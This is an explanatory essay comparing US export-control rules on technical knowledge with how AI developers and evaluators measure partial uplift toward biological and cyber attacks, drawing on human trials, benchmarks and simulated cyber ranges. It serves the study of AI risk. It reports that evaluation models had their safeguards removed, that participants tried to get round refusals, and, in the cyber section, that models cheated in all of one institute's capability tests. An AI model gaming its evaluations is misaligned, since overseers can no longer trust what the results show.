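# Export control precedents and the evaluation of partial technical help from AI models

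## What export controls and AI evaluations each have to decide

Export controls are government rules that require people to get permission before sending certain goods, software or knowledge to a foreign country or, in some cases, sharing them with a foreign person at home. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help materially with serious harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. The officials who apply the rules and the researchers who run the tests almost always have to judge things like a drawing, a machine part, a page of instructions or the answer to a technical question, rather than weapons. Each of these is usually harmless alone, but it may be the only thing someone still needs. Partial help is help that covers some steps or components of a task without completing it.

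A regulator decides whether a transfer of partial technical help needs permission, while an evaluator estimates how much a model's help changes what people can do. The regulator can rule on a drawing without knowing whether the recipient will ever build anything from it. An evaluator who finds that a model will answer questions about a dangerous task still has most of the work to do, which is to estimate how much further people get with those answers than without them.

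### Who runs export controls

Two agencies handle most US export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover dual-use items, those with both civil and military uses. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives advanced AI chips, specialised radios and fracking equipment as examples. The State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover fighter jets, missile systems and other military items, including biological agents designed or modified for military purposes. BIS uses the Commerce Control List, and DDTC uses the US Munitions List. Nuclear exports have separate regulators. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the EAR, the Nuclear Regulatory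 Commission handles goods related to reactor vessels, and the Department of Energy handles technology for producing special nuclear materials.

A licence is the agency's permission for a transfer. An item can fall under the EAR without needing a licence, and the exporter has to work out whether it needs one. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies*, a guide for staff at a US national laboratory, divides that work into screening, classification and licensing. Screening covers the destination, the recipient and the end use. Classification means finding the list entry that describes the item. An item that falls under the EAR but matches no entry is labelled EAR99.

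The destination can matter as much as the item. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that certain biological technologies can be exported without a licence to countries in the Australia Group, which includes most Western allies, but usually need BIS's authorisation to go elsewhere. The ITAR is much stricter, requiring DDTC's approval for virtually any export of controlled information to a foreign person. A first authorisation from either agency can take a month or more, though both can grant multiyear authorisations that cover repeated transfers to named recipients.

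Some transfers need a licence even though the item is on no control list. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and arms control, describes "catch-all" controls on unlisted software and technology. These apply when the item is intended for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon or its delivery system, or for a military end use in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. Of all the rules, these come closest to the problem of the missing piece, because the item is too ordinary to list and the danger depends on who wants it and what they want it for.

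### Where the lists come from

Many list entries begin in one of four international groups, known as multilateral export control regimes. The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear material, equipment and technologies that could contribute to a weapons programme in a state without nuclear weapons. The Australian Department of Defence's *Multilateral regimes* dates the group to 1974, and BIS's *Multilateral Export Control Regimes* puts its membership at 48. The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987 with seven members and now has 35. It covers missiles and other unmanned systems that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. The Wassenaar Arrangement, with 42 participating states, covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and draws up lists of items that its members agree to control.

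The Australia Group grew out of a case of partial help. After Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran in the 1980s, Australia recommended that governments harmonise their controls on precursors, the chemicals used to make such weapons. Many precursors also have ordinary industrial uses. The group formed in 1985, later added controls on production equipment and measures against biological weapons, and now has 42 member countries.

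None of the four regimes issues licences. *Multilateral Export Control and Non-Proliferation Regimes*, from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration, explains that governments write the agreed controls into their own lists and regulations. Two governments can therefore reach different decisions about the same drawing. SIPRI notes that some states are stricter than others about when software counts as "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item. The war in Ukraine has also strained the regimes, and SIPRI reports that researchers and former officials have questioned the long-term viability of those that include Russia, among them the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the missile regime.

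### Knowledge as an export

Most of what an AI model gives its users is information, so the relevant parts of export law are those about knowledge. The EAR term is "technology", which means the information needed to develop, make, use, install, run or maintain an item. Under the wording in DTSA's *Technology Definitions*, it can take any form, including blueprints, formulae, tables, computer-aided design files, spoken remarks and whatever a visitor learns by looking at a machine. Much technology in this broad sense needs no licence, because controls attach to particular listed items, and generally only to the information "required" for an item's controlled performance, characteristics or functions.

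The corresponding ITAR term is technical data. eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* defines this to include information required for the design, manufacture, operation, repair or modification of defense articles, and for several related activities. It also covers classified information about such articles, information under an invention secrecy order, and directly related software. It excludes general scientific, mathematical or engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain, basic marketing information and general descriptions of a system. The definition therefore excludes an aerodynamics textbook and a brochure on what a missile is for, but it includes instructions for manufacturing the missile unless they are in the public domain.

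Wassenaar's definition of technology covers technical assistance as well as documents. Technical assistance means advice, training, instruction or services, whether or not anyone hands over a file.

Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A release can happen through a conversation, an email or a look at equipment that reveals the information. In an example from Bloomfield and colleagues, an American citizen chatting with a Canadian in a Manhattan office shares material that includes controlled biological information, which makes it an export to Canada. As with a shipment, whether the release needs a licence depends on which regulations and which list entry apply.

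BIS's *Deemed exports* states that the deemed export rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents of the United States. For someone with ties to several countries, only the most recent citizenship or permanent residency counts under the EAR, whereas under the ITAR a release is an export to every country where the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* advises that most university research involves no deemed export, because the information is either uncontrolled or excluded. In June 2026 the US government also restricted access to AI models by nationality, ordering the developer Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its models, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government had lifted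 the restrictions by the end of the month, Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

### What an evaluation measures

An impressive skill in a model is not necessarily dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes testing how much closer a capability moves a particular actor toward a specified harmful outcome. For instance, a model can produce propaganda at scale, but political influence also requires an audience and a platform. Evaluators therefore have to name the actor and the harm before they can learn much from the test.

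In biology, evaluation teams usually combine subject experts with red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how these teams probe a model at each stage of the path to a weapon. They set short-answer questions and multistep tasks, hold long conversations with the model, and use harmless organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Nearly all of these exercises test partial help, since each covers a single stage or skill. The evaluator then has to infer from the results how much the model would help with the whole path.

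The quantity that evaluators would most like to know is uplift: how much better someone does at a harmful task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that safety research has concentrated on whether a model ever produces dangerous content, and should ask instead whether it meaningfully increases the harm its users can do. They propose a ratio,

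U = HAI / H,

where HAI is the performance of people working with the model and H is the performance of people working without it. Suppose that 10 people in 100 complete some task with ordinary tools and 30 in 100 complete it with the model. Then U is 3. It is also 3 if the figures are 1 and 3, so the ratio needs the raw numbers beside it.

When the model supplies the missing piece, this formula divides by zero. If people never succeed without the model but sometimes succeed with it, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues flag that result for the highest scrutiny. The idea is sound, but a small trial can produce an infinite U by chance. If none of ten unaided people succeeds, the true unaided success rate could still be as high as about one in four (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

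H stands for the baseline, which is what people can do without the model, usually with ordinary internet access. If the comparison group had no search engine, the model's measured benefit would include everything a search engine could have supplied. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want that group to have web search, documentation and whatever else is typically available.

Choosing the baseline is difficult. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 specialists who had run or were running uplift studies, which are mostly randomised trials comparing people with and without access to a model. Some of the studies limited the comparison group to basic internet search or non-AI tools, and others gave it human experts or alternative software. The paper distinguishes the control condition, which is the comparison group inside one study, from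 the baseline, which is the reference point for comparing results across studies or over time. The two can diverge as AI spreads into everyday tools. If evaluators measure each new model against a world that already contains the last one, every step may look small while the total change is large, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. Some developers fix the reference point instead. OpenAI's policy, for example, compares biological and chemical help with the tools available in 2021. This prevents the drift, but each year the comparison moves further from the tools a real attacker would have.

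A trial also tests only the route its designers chose. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on routes nobody studied. This is a bigger problem for partial help than for complete help, because a component that adds nothing on one route may be what somebody lacks on another.

### Why developers act on the results

A developer needs to know whether a model requires protection before an attack happens, so it tests the model's capabilities and commits to stronger safeguards if the results reach a stated level. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies of this general type. Nine of them set capability thresholds, and nine named conditions under which they would halt deployment. The safeguards include security against theft of the model's weights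 (the learned numbers that make it work) and measures to stop users from misusing the model. Some public rules now take a similar approach. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk.

At that point a measurement begins to work like a licensing decision, with the developer granting permission. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies increasingly rely on outside evaluators before deployment, but that those evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. An estimate made under those conditions may be the best available and still be a weak basis for a decision to release.

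### Permission without uplift, and uplift without permission

A regulator and an evaluator can reach opposite answers about the same piece of help. If someone sends a controlled drawing to a foreign engineer who could have produced it unaided, the transfer may well need a licence, because the definition of technology does not depend on what the recipient already knew. The uplift, however, is close to zero. When a model gathers published material, explains it and corrects a novice's mistakes, the novice may get much further than with a search engine, even though published information is outside the EAR. A control list therefore does not measure uplift, and a finding of high uplift does not establish that anyone broke an export rule.

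The regulator also usually considers a particular transfer, and can screen the recipient and ask about the end use. An evaluator is testing a model that may answer very large numbers of strangers, and has to choose which kind of user to study.

Even so, regulators and evaluators face much the same decisions when they judge partial help. They have to decide which pieces matter when a project draws on many and only a few help with the hard part. They also have to decide how complete a set of pieces must be before it counts, and how much to subtract for help that was already available. Advice needs its own rule, because a conversation can pass on what no document contains. Finally, they have to settle what proof is enough to act on when nobody has built a weapon.

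## How trials with people score partial help

A trial that compares people with and without a model can score them by partial credit, which counts each step a participant gets right even if the whole task fails, or by end-to-end success, which counts only the people who complete the whole task. End-to-end success is closer to the event an evaluator worries about, but few people complete a hard task, so a trial may produce only a handful of successes. Partial credit gives researchers more to analyse, because most people get at least some steps right.

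### OpenAI's 2024 trial

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4, then the company's leading model, with 100 people. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. All were US citizens or permanent residents. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4.

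The participants wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of a biological attack from the first idea to the release, and did no laboratory work. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific based each task on a different process and biological agent so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan for a particular weapon. This was a sensible precaution, but because no participant attempted one connected plan, the trial could measure help only with individual stages.

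Expert graders, who did not know which participants had used the model, marked each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the details those steps needed), and innovation (whether it found new approaches). OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants how hard they had found it. An accuracy score of 10 meant that the answer would complete the task. If a participant missed an early step, the graders gave no points for more advanced steps in the same category, because the early failure would have prevented them. Two answers with the same number of correct steps could therefore get quite different scores, depending on which steps were missing.

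Access to GPT-4 raised the mean accuracy score by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and the mean completeness score by 0.82 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, and using the model saved no time. The completeness gain may also be partly due to writing habits, because models write long, detailed answers, whereas someone searching the web may find a detail and not write it down.

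The experts and students used different versions of the model, which may explain why the experts seemed to gain more from it. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students spent some of their time trying to get round the standard version's refusals. The students were also more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and the company declined to draw strong conclusions from the comparison.

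OpenAI was unsure what score should cause alarm. In principle only a 10 counted as success, but very few people scored even a 9, except on the task of forming an idea. OpenAI therefore set 8 as its threshold for increased concern and counted how many people reached it. On almost every task, more people did so with GPT-4, but again the difference was not statistically significant. The count adds information to the mean, because an average gain of 0.88 could come from many bad answers becoming slightly less bad or from a few good answers becoming workable, and the second would be far more worrying. But the count depends on the choice of threshold, and OpenAI acknowledged that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. It also questioned the usual significance tests, because they mainly guard against false alarms, and a missed danger could do much more harm.

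### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI help with written tasks carries over to laboratory work. They recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant methods. After giving everyone four hours of training in how to use AI models, they randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and AI models and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off.

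Together, the five tasks resembled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but used harmless substitutes. Participants began with pipetting. The three core tasks were growing cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. A fifth task was to measure a quantity of RNA. The researchers set objectives but gave no instructions, and participants had to work out which materials they needed. They could try each task as often as they liked. Every task had a criterion for success and an intermediate milestone. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

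The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues chose in advance, was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models and five of the 76 without completed all three. The table gives the success and milestone rates for the tasks after pipetting, along with the ratio of the success rates and its 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true ratios that fits the data).

| Task | Milestone: models | Milestone: internet only | Success: models | Success: internet only | Ratio of success rates |
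|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 75.3% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 28.6% | 23.7% | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 13.0% | 13.2% | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 18.2% | 9.2% | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | – | – | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

Every interval includes 1, the value for no effect. The best evidence of a benefit is in cell culture. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded at it, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. People with models also finished it about six days sooner on average.

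The group with models did better on most parts of the sequence but slightly worse on the whole. Fourteen people with models produced the virus, compared with nine without. But only four of the fourteen also completed the cloning, compared with five of the nine. These numbers are so small that chance could easily explain the difference. Still, an evaluator who saw only the virus results would have expected the models to help more people complete the whole sequence.

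The chat transcripts suggest that participants struggled with cloning because the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. For cell culture, the models gave them usable step-by-step instructions. Participants with models sent their first request for cloning materials sooner than those without, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

### Counting steps

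Hong and colleagues also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each participant got. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all except the final step of cloning. The researchers used each participant's furthest step to estimate the probability that the models helped, which ranged from 81% to 96% depending on the task. They argue that this measure picks up progress that a pass-or-fail score misses, and that someone who gets further may be more likely to finish eventually.

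I would not read 21 out of 22 as 21 separate successes, however.

Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts as having passed the first four, so an early lead carries forward. Eight of the 22 steps require no correct result. Four record only that a participant reported starting a task, three that the participant requested materials (right or wrong), and one that the participant tried cell culture and failed at the first stage. Part of the lead therefore comes from participants being more ready to start. That could matter in real life, since many projects fail at the start, but it is a weaker finding than the step count suggests.

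Milestones can also mislead. In virus production, 14 people with models met the final criterion but only 10 met the supposedly earlier milestone, because the two measured different properties of the sample. The team had also lowered the final criterion to a fifth of its original level, because it had given participants too little material to make the original level realistic. It made this change after the trial ended but before learning who had been in which group. Even a pass-or-fail score therefore depends on a judgement about where to set the threshold.

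Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues ran an additional, unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences between tasks and between people. It estimated that models multiply the success rate by 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval (the range to which the analysis gives 95% probability) of 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the same method gave a ratio of 1.32, although the raw counts gave 0.79. The pooled estimate is above 1 because it also draws on the tasks where the group with models did better. This is reasonable if the tasks are alike, but less so if cloning held people back in a way that models could not help with. The upper limit is probably the most useful part of the result, because it suggests that a typical gain of more than about 2.6 times is unlikely for these novices and these models.

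### What the internet-only groups could use

Both trials compared using the model with using the internet without AI. OpenAI disqualified anyone in its control group who used a generative model, including those built into search engines. Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and the AI summaries that appear above search results. Their participants could read discussion forums but could not post a question, send an email or join a chat.

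These restrictions make the model's contribution easier to isolate, but they remove help that a person might have outside the trial, such as advice from someone with laboratory experience. Four of the 76 people in the laboratory trial's internet group reported occasional use of AI tools, though excluding those four people did not change any of the conclusions.

On written tasks, the internet is a hard baseline to beat. OpenAI's team found more dangerous material online than it had expected, and concluded that a lack of laboratory access and expertise was more likely to hold people back than a lack of information. The baseline consists of published information, which is often free of export controls and includes video as well as text. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

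### Anthropic's graded plans

Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 asked participants for a plan rather than separate answers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps. The institute listed no human uplift trial for the other six developers it compared, although OpenAI had run one in 2024.

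Anthropic divided the average score of people who had the model by that of the control group, and reported a ratio of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4. This resembles the uplift ratio of Vaccaro and colleagues, but it compares average scores rather than rates of success. If a plan has ten essential steps, and the control group gets three right on average while the group with the model gets eight, the ratio is 2.7. But if every plan still contains at least one fatal mistake, no plan in either group would work.

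When a mistake would make a whole plan fail, OpenAI's graders took away the points for whatever depended on it. In a later trial with experts, Anthropic recorded such mistakes separately from the score. Its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reported higher scores and fewer critical errors than with earlier models, but found that the remaining errors still made the protocols unworkable. Reporting the two results separately seems better than combining them into one score, because readers can then see that the plans improved but would still have failed.

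Anthropic acted on the 2025 results without waiting for a plan that worked. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, after testing, the company could not rule out the level of uplift that called for its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter tier of protection, so it released the model with those safeguards. The decision drew on about ten kinds of evidence, including the planning trial, expert red-teaming and automated tests.

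By autumn 2026 Anthropic was also studying what models add to the work of experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from the November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 but with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. The exercise had two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. But no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

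An evaluator would see a large effect by looking only at the time saved, but little of practical use by looking only at feasibility. The estimates of time saved also came from graders' judgements, which are weaker evidence than a control group's measured performance. Participants' impressions may be weaker still. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, people without models became more convinced over the eight weeks that a model would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that the models were helping.

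### What result would cross a threshold

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes two levels of chemical and biological capability. CB-1 relates to "the synthesis of non-novel weapons" and CB-2 to "the synthesis of novel weapons". Anthropic treated Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It found that the model had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept Claude Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, and that these weaknesses limited the model's ability to replace scarce human expertise.

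Partial results seem to count differently at the two levels. The Claude Opus 4 decision, which predates the CB labels, shows that a developer can adopt safeguards against help with known weapons because it cannot rule out serious uplift, even if no participant has completed anything. For CB-2, even considerable help has not been enough. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card describes the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". The company thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still placed it below the threshold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company then revised the threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2, but asked Anthropic to specify what kind of higher number would have triggered it. A feasibility score of 3 out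 of 10 was evidently too low, but it is unclear whether a 6, or one excellent report among many poor ones, would have been enough.

OpenAI's "High" level covers help for novices. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains that OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent this classification because it might "meaningfully help novices" with biological threats. In June 2025, the company's executives already expected some successors of its o3 model to reach this level (Fortune, 2025). The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework puts help for experts one level higher, at "Critical", which applies if a model would enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A partial result could meet the "High" wording if the help were meaningful, but in 2024 OpenAI could not turn "meaningful" into a number. A gain of one point on a ten-point scale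 might qualify if it supplied the one step that novices cannot work out, but might not if it only made their answers more detailed.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets its first level for biological and chemical misuse by whether a model gives actors with low to medium resources uplift that results in additional expected harm on a severe scale. A trial score alone cannot establish this. An evaluator would also have to estimate how many people might try, how often they would succeed unaided, and how much damage a success would do. Depending on those estimates, the pooled ratio of 1.42 from the laboratory trial could imply an alarming or a negligible increase in harm.

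### Small samples, written plans and ageing models

These trials are small. OpenAI had 25 people in each combination of expertise and access, and Anthropic's planning groups had eight to ten. Even the 153 people in the laboratory trial were too few, because the researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks, and the actual rates were much lower. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, which were also much too high. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 250 to 300 people in each group.

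Recruiting more people costs more, and every participant in a trial like OpenAI's also learns something about biological threats. OpenAI deliberately limited the number of participants for this second reason. Partial credit helps by getting more information from each person. Another response is to act before the evidence is conclusive. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejects waiting to see whether a biological threat occurs before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. That is a good argument for caution when a trial finds nothing, though it does not make a small trial more informative.

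Another objection is that a good written plan may be no use in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems they could solve at a computer, and found that access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Its headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the accuracy rates is nearer 3.5. Both are much larger than the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated for laboratory tasks. The tasks and participants differed, so the gap does not cleanly measure how much of the benefit is lost in the laboratory, but it is consistent with models helping more with answers than with handling cells. The novice study found no gain on long-form virology questions, where people with models scored 0.534 and those without scored 0.582, a difference small enough to be chance.

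Written trials can still cover things that a laboratory trial leaves out, though neither kind covers the whole route. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and materials, and did not ask them to combine the separate tasks into one project. Anthropic's 2025 trial was about acquisition, so it tested some of the planning that Hong and colleagues had done for their participants. OpenAI studied information because it thought easier access to it was the most immediate risk from the models of the time.

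Newer models also replace the ones tested before a study is published. The laboratory trial began with models available in June 2025. GPT-5 became available partway through, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. The paper came out in February 2026, and by November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) had announced models several generations newer. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. They also point to newer specialised systems that make fewer errors in sequence analysis, one of the things that held participants back in cloning. The finding that models did not help with cloning may therefore be the first to go out of date.

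Shorter exercises can keep up with new releases, as Anthropic's do, but they rely more on graders' estimates and less on watching what people achieve. Mowshowitz expects someone will eventually find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and doubts that this method would reveal the change in advance.

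## How automated tests score partial progress

Evaluators also test models without human participants. They can repeat such a test on every new version of a model, which would be too slow with people. But these tests have no unaided group, so they measure only what the model can do, and evaluators have to infer uplift from that. A partial score on a quiz means the model knows part of a subject, while in a simulated attack it may mean that the model stopped halfway or succeeded on only some attempts.

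### Questions near dangerous knowledge

Publishing a quiz about building weapons would reveal some of the knowledge needed to build them, so *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests related knowledge instead. The benchmark, whose name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop.

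The WMDP paper sorts knowledge into three levels. In biology, the lowest covers general facts, such as what mitochondria do, the middle covers expert-level virology, and the highest covers instructions for weapons. The benchmark tests only the middle level. Its questions cover precursors, which are work that comes before the dangerous knowledge; neighbours, which are less sensitive topics in the same area; and components, which are some of the several things an attacker would need to know. Components are the closest match to partial help. Some also have harmless uses, so the benchmark uses components that are useful mainly for attacks.

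The team then removed sensitive and export-controlled material. They immediately dropped any question that subject experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question, since most of the concerns were about those subjects. Finally, with help from outside lawyers, the team assessed the publication against US export controls, including the ITAR and the EAR. This filtering allowed the team to release the test publicly, but it also removed the knowledge that evaluators worry about most.

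To check that the remaining questions were still a useful proxy, Li and colleagues kept 122 of the rejected biology questions as a private test. Two open models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, a procedure that removes chosen knowledge from a trained model. This is decent evidence that the proxy worked for those two models. It might not work for a model whose developer excluded only the most sensitive material from the training data, because that model could do well on the public questions and badly on the private ones.

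A low score on WMDP is more informative than a high one. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. Yi-34B scored 76% in biology, where guessing would give 25%. Unlearning reduced this to 31% and lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by only about four points. In Zephyr-7B, however, unlearning also removed knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. The dangerous and ordinary parts of a subject are evidently hard to separate, so a high score may mean little more than that a model knows virology well.

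### Tests of laboratory judgement

Newer biology tests put more weight on the practical judgement that laboratory work requires. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical work in virology laboratories, especially working out why experiments fail. It comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose researchers also worked on WMDP. Some questions depend on images, and some on tacit knowledge, which is usually learned on the job. SecureBio also uses World Class Bio, which covers very rare expert knowledge. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers similar laboratory skills for pathogens that biosecurity experts selected because of their potential use in weapons.

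Leading models do very well on tests like these. In December 2025, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described models as rapidly surpassing expert baselines. SecureBio found that a pre-release OpenAI model beat every other developer's models on World Class Bio, but did not beat OpenAI's previous best. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks a newer model, Beam, among the best on the Virology Capabilities Test.

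Two scores on the same test may not be comparable. Beam's developers used a 279-question version but left out the 172 questions that require images, so its score covers only 107. Comparisons with human experts are also inexact, because experts often answer only a subset of the questions, whereas a model usually answers them all. If each expert gets questions from their own specialty, the comparison favours the experts. Beating them is then impressive, but it does not show that a model could complete a project. If a project depended on ten answers and a model had an 80% chance of getting each one right, at least one would be wrong in about nine projects out of ten, assuming that the errors were independent and nobody caught them.

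High scores have also made these tests less useful for ruling out danger. A developer could argue that a model that failed a quiz knew too little to help much, but the strongest models now pass. Anthropic therefore reported automated biology tests alongside expert red-teaming and two uplift trials in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI treated the August 2026 versions of its GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna models as "High" capability in both biology and cybersecurity.

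### Counting steps in a simulated attack

In cybersecurity, a model can attempt the harmful task itself in a simulation. AISI uses two main kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag", which usually tests a single skill. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to link many steps into a complete attack.

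AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a range with 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover of a company network. AISI estimates that the steps would take a person 20 hours. It reports the average number of steps completed per attempt and how many attempts completed the whole attack. The table combines these results with later ones from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and from tests on a harder range, Zero Energy, which AISI published in December 2026.

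| Range | Model | Average steps | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | None |
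| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | – | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 12 of 12 |

The number of steps a model completes depends on how much computing the evaluator allows. AISI stopped each attempt on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving at that point. On its shorter tasks, AISI sets a limit of 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. Within that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time, and it always solved the sixth once AISI removed the limit. An evaluator who saw only the capped result might have wrongly concluded that the model lacked a skill.

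A step count can also mislead when early steps block later ones. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the test did not measure what it could do in the industrial part. Evaluators also have to check how a model reached each step, because AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

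*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that Zero Energy, unlike AISI's earlier ranges, has no planted route for models to find, so there is no fixed list of steps to count. The models' only goal was to gain administrative control of the systems in the research part of a fictional company's network. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

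*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the conditions were easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automated protection but nobody responding to alerts, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, though it thought a person steering the model might improve the results. Zero Energy therefore shows that the model has a dangerous ability, but not how much it would help an attacker.

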